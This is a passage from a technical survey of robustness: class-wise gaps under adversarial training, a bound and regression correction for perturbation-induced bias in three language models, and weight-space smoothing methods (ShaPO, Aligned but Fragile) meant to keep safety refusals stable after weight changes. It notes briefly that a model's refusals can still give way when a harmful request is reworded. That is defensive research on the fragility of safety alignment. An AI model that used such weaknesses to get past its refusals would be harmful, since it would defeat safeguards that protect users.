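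This can't be the whole explanation, because it predicts that the easier class improves, but the error on cars more than tripled. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) found similar gaps across datasets and architectures, and attributes them partly to some classes having similar features, which makes them easy to confuse.

### Repairs aimed at the weakest classes

*To be Robust or to be Fair* tested two remedies. One gives more weight to the errors of weak classes, and the other trains those classes against larger changes, up to twice the usual size. Together, they cut the worst class's error under attack from 82.7% to 69.5%. The average error under attack fell from 56.4% to 52.7%, while the average error on unaltered images rose from 15.5% to 17.0%.

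Training weak classes against larger changes is close to smoothing the rough regions directly. Used alone, it lowered the worst error under attack to 75.5%. This supports the idea that targeted smoothing reduces failures, at least under attack. But the classes were chosen by their error rates, not by a separate measurement of smoothness.

Many variants followed, and *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) describes some that penalize the variance between classes, train on the worst class or adjust the training attack for each class. The weakest class on the training images may not be the weakest on new ones, and Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization*, found that reweighting can make this mismatch worse. They instead penalize the norm of the confusion matrix under attack, an approach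 related to the eigenvalue penalty for smoothed classifiers. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack, a strong combination of attacks, before and after they fine-tuned existing models.

| Data and starting model | Average | Worst class |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 52.5% → 53.4% | 23.2% → 35.6% |
| CIFAR-10, larger network trained with a million generated images | 63.3% → 62.7% | 35.1% → 39.3% |
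| Tiny-ImageNet, 200 classes | 31.3% → 31.1% | 0% → 4% |

The gain was much smaller for the stronger CIFAR-10 model, whose worst class still failed 61% of the time under attack. Tiny-ImageNet has only 50 test images per class, so 4% is two images.

The same classes remain weak across many models. In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) audited 17 robust CIFAR-10 classifiers and found that cats were the weakest class in 13 of them and dogs in the other four. They also report that more robust models have larger gaps between classes, but this depends on how the gap is measured. The absolute gap can grow simply because all the scores are larger. The Gini coefficient, which measures relative inequality, was between 0.11 and 0.14 for the five models with the highest average scores and between 0.19 and 0.33 for the five with the lowest.

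Shah and colleagues multiply the margin between class probabilities by √(π/2) and call the resulting score a certified distance. This gives a valid radius for a classifier averaged over Gaussian noise, but not for an ordinary one, which can have a large margin very close to a boundary. The scores also depend heavily on confidence. Two of the models had similar robust accuracies, 74.5% and 72.9%, but average scores of 0.11 and 0.49.

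Smoothing a model can largely stop an attack from widening a gap between groups of people without closing the gap that was already there. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) studied Adult, a dataset of census records used to predict income, and measured the difference between groups in how often the model gives a positive prediction. Adversarial training removed 86–90% of the growth in this difference under attack but barely changed the difference on unaltered data. Adding an explicit limit on the difference cut it by about half, and balanced accuracy under attack stayed 3–8 points above that of ordinary training.

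### When random changes push in one direction

A language model may lose accuracy because small changes to its prompts push its output in a consistent direction. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, call this average movement perturbation-induced bias. If M(x) is one of the model's outputs and δ is a random change to its numerical input, the bias is

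E[M(x + δ) − M(x)]

where E is the average over the random changes. For example, the functions x and |x| both have a Lipschitz constant of 1. If a random change moves the input from 0 to −1 or 1 with equal probability, the output of the first function doesn't change on average, but that of the second always rises by 1. The Lipschitz constant limits how far an output can move, but it does not show whether the movements cancel out.

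Suppose the input has n coordinates, each of which changes independently by at most c. Let C be the largest bias, in either direction, among m inputs, and let γ be the Lipschitz constant. Zhou and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − φ, none of the m outputs moves by more than

C + cγ√(2n · ln(2m/φ))

In the proof, changing one coordinate can move the output by at most 2cγ, so a standard inequality limits how far the output is likely to stray from its average. The added C accounts for movement of the average, and the m in the logarithm accounts for the chance of a failure at any of the m inputs.

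They conclude that reducing γ cannot make up for a large C. But the two are not independent. A change of at most c in each coordinate has a 2-norm of at most c√n, so neither the output nor its average can move by more than cγ√n. A small enough γ would therefore remove the bias too. With the study's values of m = 70 and φ = 0.05, the second term of the bound alone is about four times the simple limit of cγ√n. Another version of the bound replaces the Lipschitz term with √(Vm/φ), where V is the largest variance of the output change, and can be tighter than the simple limit.

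A better reason why a lower Lipschitz constant may not help is that scores can shrink without changing the model's answers. Suppose a model answers "yes" when a score is above 0, and the score is 0.5 on the original prompt but typing errors lower it by 0.8 on average. Halving every score halves the Lipschitz constant, but the average score with typing errors is still negative, at −0.15 instead of −0.3. Adding 0.8 to the score corrects the average error without making the function smoother.

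A constant correction works only if the changes shift the scores of different inputs in the same direction. If the changes move one input's score from −0.6 to 0.4 and another's from 0.6 to −0.4, the order of the scores reverses, and adding a constant can't restore both answers.

### Tests on three language models

Zhou and colleagues tested such corrections on the base versions of Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-7B. They altered either each prompt's format, such as its numbering and punctuation, or its text, by adding typing errors, invisible characters and markup. The main tests used nine classification tasks on which a model did well with the original prompts but usually lost accuracy on altered ones. Each task had 200 examples, each with 200 altered versions. They fitted the correction on some examples and tested it on others.

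A constant correction could improve both accuracy and the bounds on output movement on the training data in only 7 of 23 cases. Zhou and colleagues therefore also fitted a correction that varies with the input, using linear regression to predict the movement of each answer's score from the model's final features. Fitting it requires clean and altered versions of some prompts but no correct answers, and using it adds almost no computation.

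The table shows averages across tasks, based on balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight.

| Model and type of change | Accuracy lost | Share of the loss recovered | Effect on original prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, format | 26.2% | 20.1% | −4.9% |
| Olmo, format | 16.7% | 67.8% | −3.7% |
| Qwen, format | 17.9% | 93.4% | −2.9% |
| Llama, text | 21.3% | 66.4% | −16.4% |
| Olmo, text | 26.9% | 51.1% | −12.8% |
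| Qwen, text | 2.8% | 55.2% | −1.1% |

The correction improved accuracy on altered prompts in 33 of 35 combinations of task, model and type of change, but it lowered accuracy on the original prompts in 26. On a task about classifying stereotypes, format changes had lowered Llama's accuracy by 2.3 percentage points, and the correction lowered it by another 3.9. Without that task, Llama's average recovery for format changes would rise to 58%. On a task about choosing the sentence that makes a story consistent, the correction lowered Olmo's accuracy by 1.3 points on prompts with altered formats and by 9.6 on the originals.

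The choice of tasks also favored the method. In a wider set of 24 tasks, the format changes raised Llama's accuracy on eight tasks, and the correction lowered accuracy on the altered prompts in nine.

The correction helps overall only if enough prompts contain such changes. If it gains g points on altered prompts and loses l points on original ones, the altered share must exceed l/(l + g). For Llama on the story-consistency task with format changes, g was 16.9 and l was 1.9, so the threshold is 10%. On a science question-answering task with text changes, g was 2.3 and l was 36.3, so the threshold is 94%.

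The correction also made more answers certifiable. For Qwen with format changes, the share of examples with a certificate of at least 90% accuracy across random changes rose from 9% to 56%. These certificates don't cover changes an attacker chooses. The experiments measured accuracy on ordinary tasks, so they don't show whether the correction would stabilize refusals.

### Smoothing over weights instead of inputs

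Training against disturbed activations made some models' refusals more stable under similar disturbances. Two studies from 2026 extend this idea to changes in the weights, which can occur when developers compress a model or train it further.

*Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ShaPO, which trains a model to prefer safe responses even after a small, harmful change to its weights. ShaPO first trains a probe to separate safe from unsafe responses, then selects the 1% of neurons whose weights align best with the probe's direction. Each update changes the selected weights in the direction that increases the loss most, computes the gradient at the changed weights, and uses that gradient to update the original model. ShaPO targets so few neurons because changing fewer than 0.5% of them accounted for over 80%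 of the worst-case rise in loss.

If L is the loss, τ is the level at which behavior becomes unsafe and λ is the largest curvature in the selected directions, the safe size of a weight change is roughly

√(2(τ − L)/λ)

Cutting the curvature to a quarter would double this distance. The formula is only an approximation, valid for small changes when the gradient at the starting point is negligible.

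*Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds a short stage after ordinary safety training. Each step tries moving the weights a small distance in a random direction and the same distance in the opposite direction, compares the two losses, and updates the weights towards the lower one. Repeating this reduces the average loss over nearby weights, much as randomized smoothing averages over nearby inputs. A few steps made safety behavior more robust to noise in the weights or activations, and preserved it when no noise was added.

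Liu and colleagues measure fragility by how much random noise in the weights θ raises the loss on average:

E[L(θ + ρv)] − L(θ)

Here v is random noise and ρ sets its size. They prove that one suitable step reduces this gap if ordinary training has converged and the step is small enough. But the loss with noise matters as well as the gap, because the gap can also shrink when the loss without noise rises. If the loss without noise rises from 0.10 to 0.15 and the loss with noise stays at 0.50, the gap falls from 0.40 to 0.35 although the model performs no better under noise.

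Smoothness over weights is a different property from smoothness over inputs. For example, the one-weight network f(x) = wx has slope w with respect to its input and slope x with respect to its weight. With w = 100 and x = 0.01, the output is 1, and these slopes are 100 and 0.01. With w = 0.01 and x = 100, the output is still 1, but the slopes are 0.01 and 100. The reward radius in the previous section also measured sensitivity to weights.

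Robustness to weight changes and robustness to input changes are related in some cases. In a feedforward network with first-layer weights W, adding δ to the input x has the same effect on the output as adding Wδxᵀ/‖x‖² to W. If the network's decision at x withstands every first-layer change of size up to ρ, it also withstands every input change for which ‖Wδ‖ ≤ ρ‖x‖. Neither method provides this guarantee, because ShaPO protects only selected weights, and Liu and colleagues average over random changes.

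ShaPO improved safety on benchmarks from sources other than its training data, which suggests that smoothness over weights can help aligned behavior generalize. But a model that keeps refusing the same harmful requests after its weights change can still answer one when a user rewords it.
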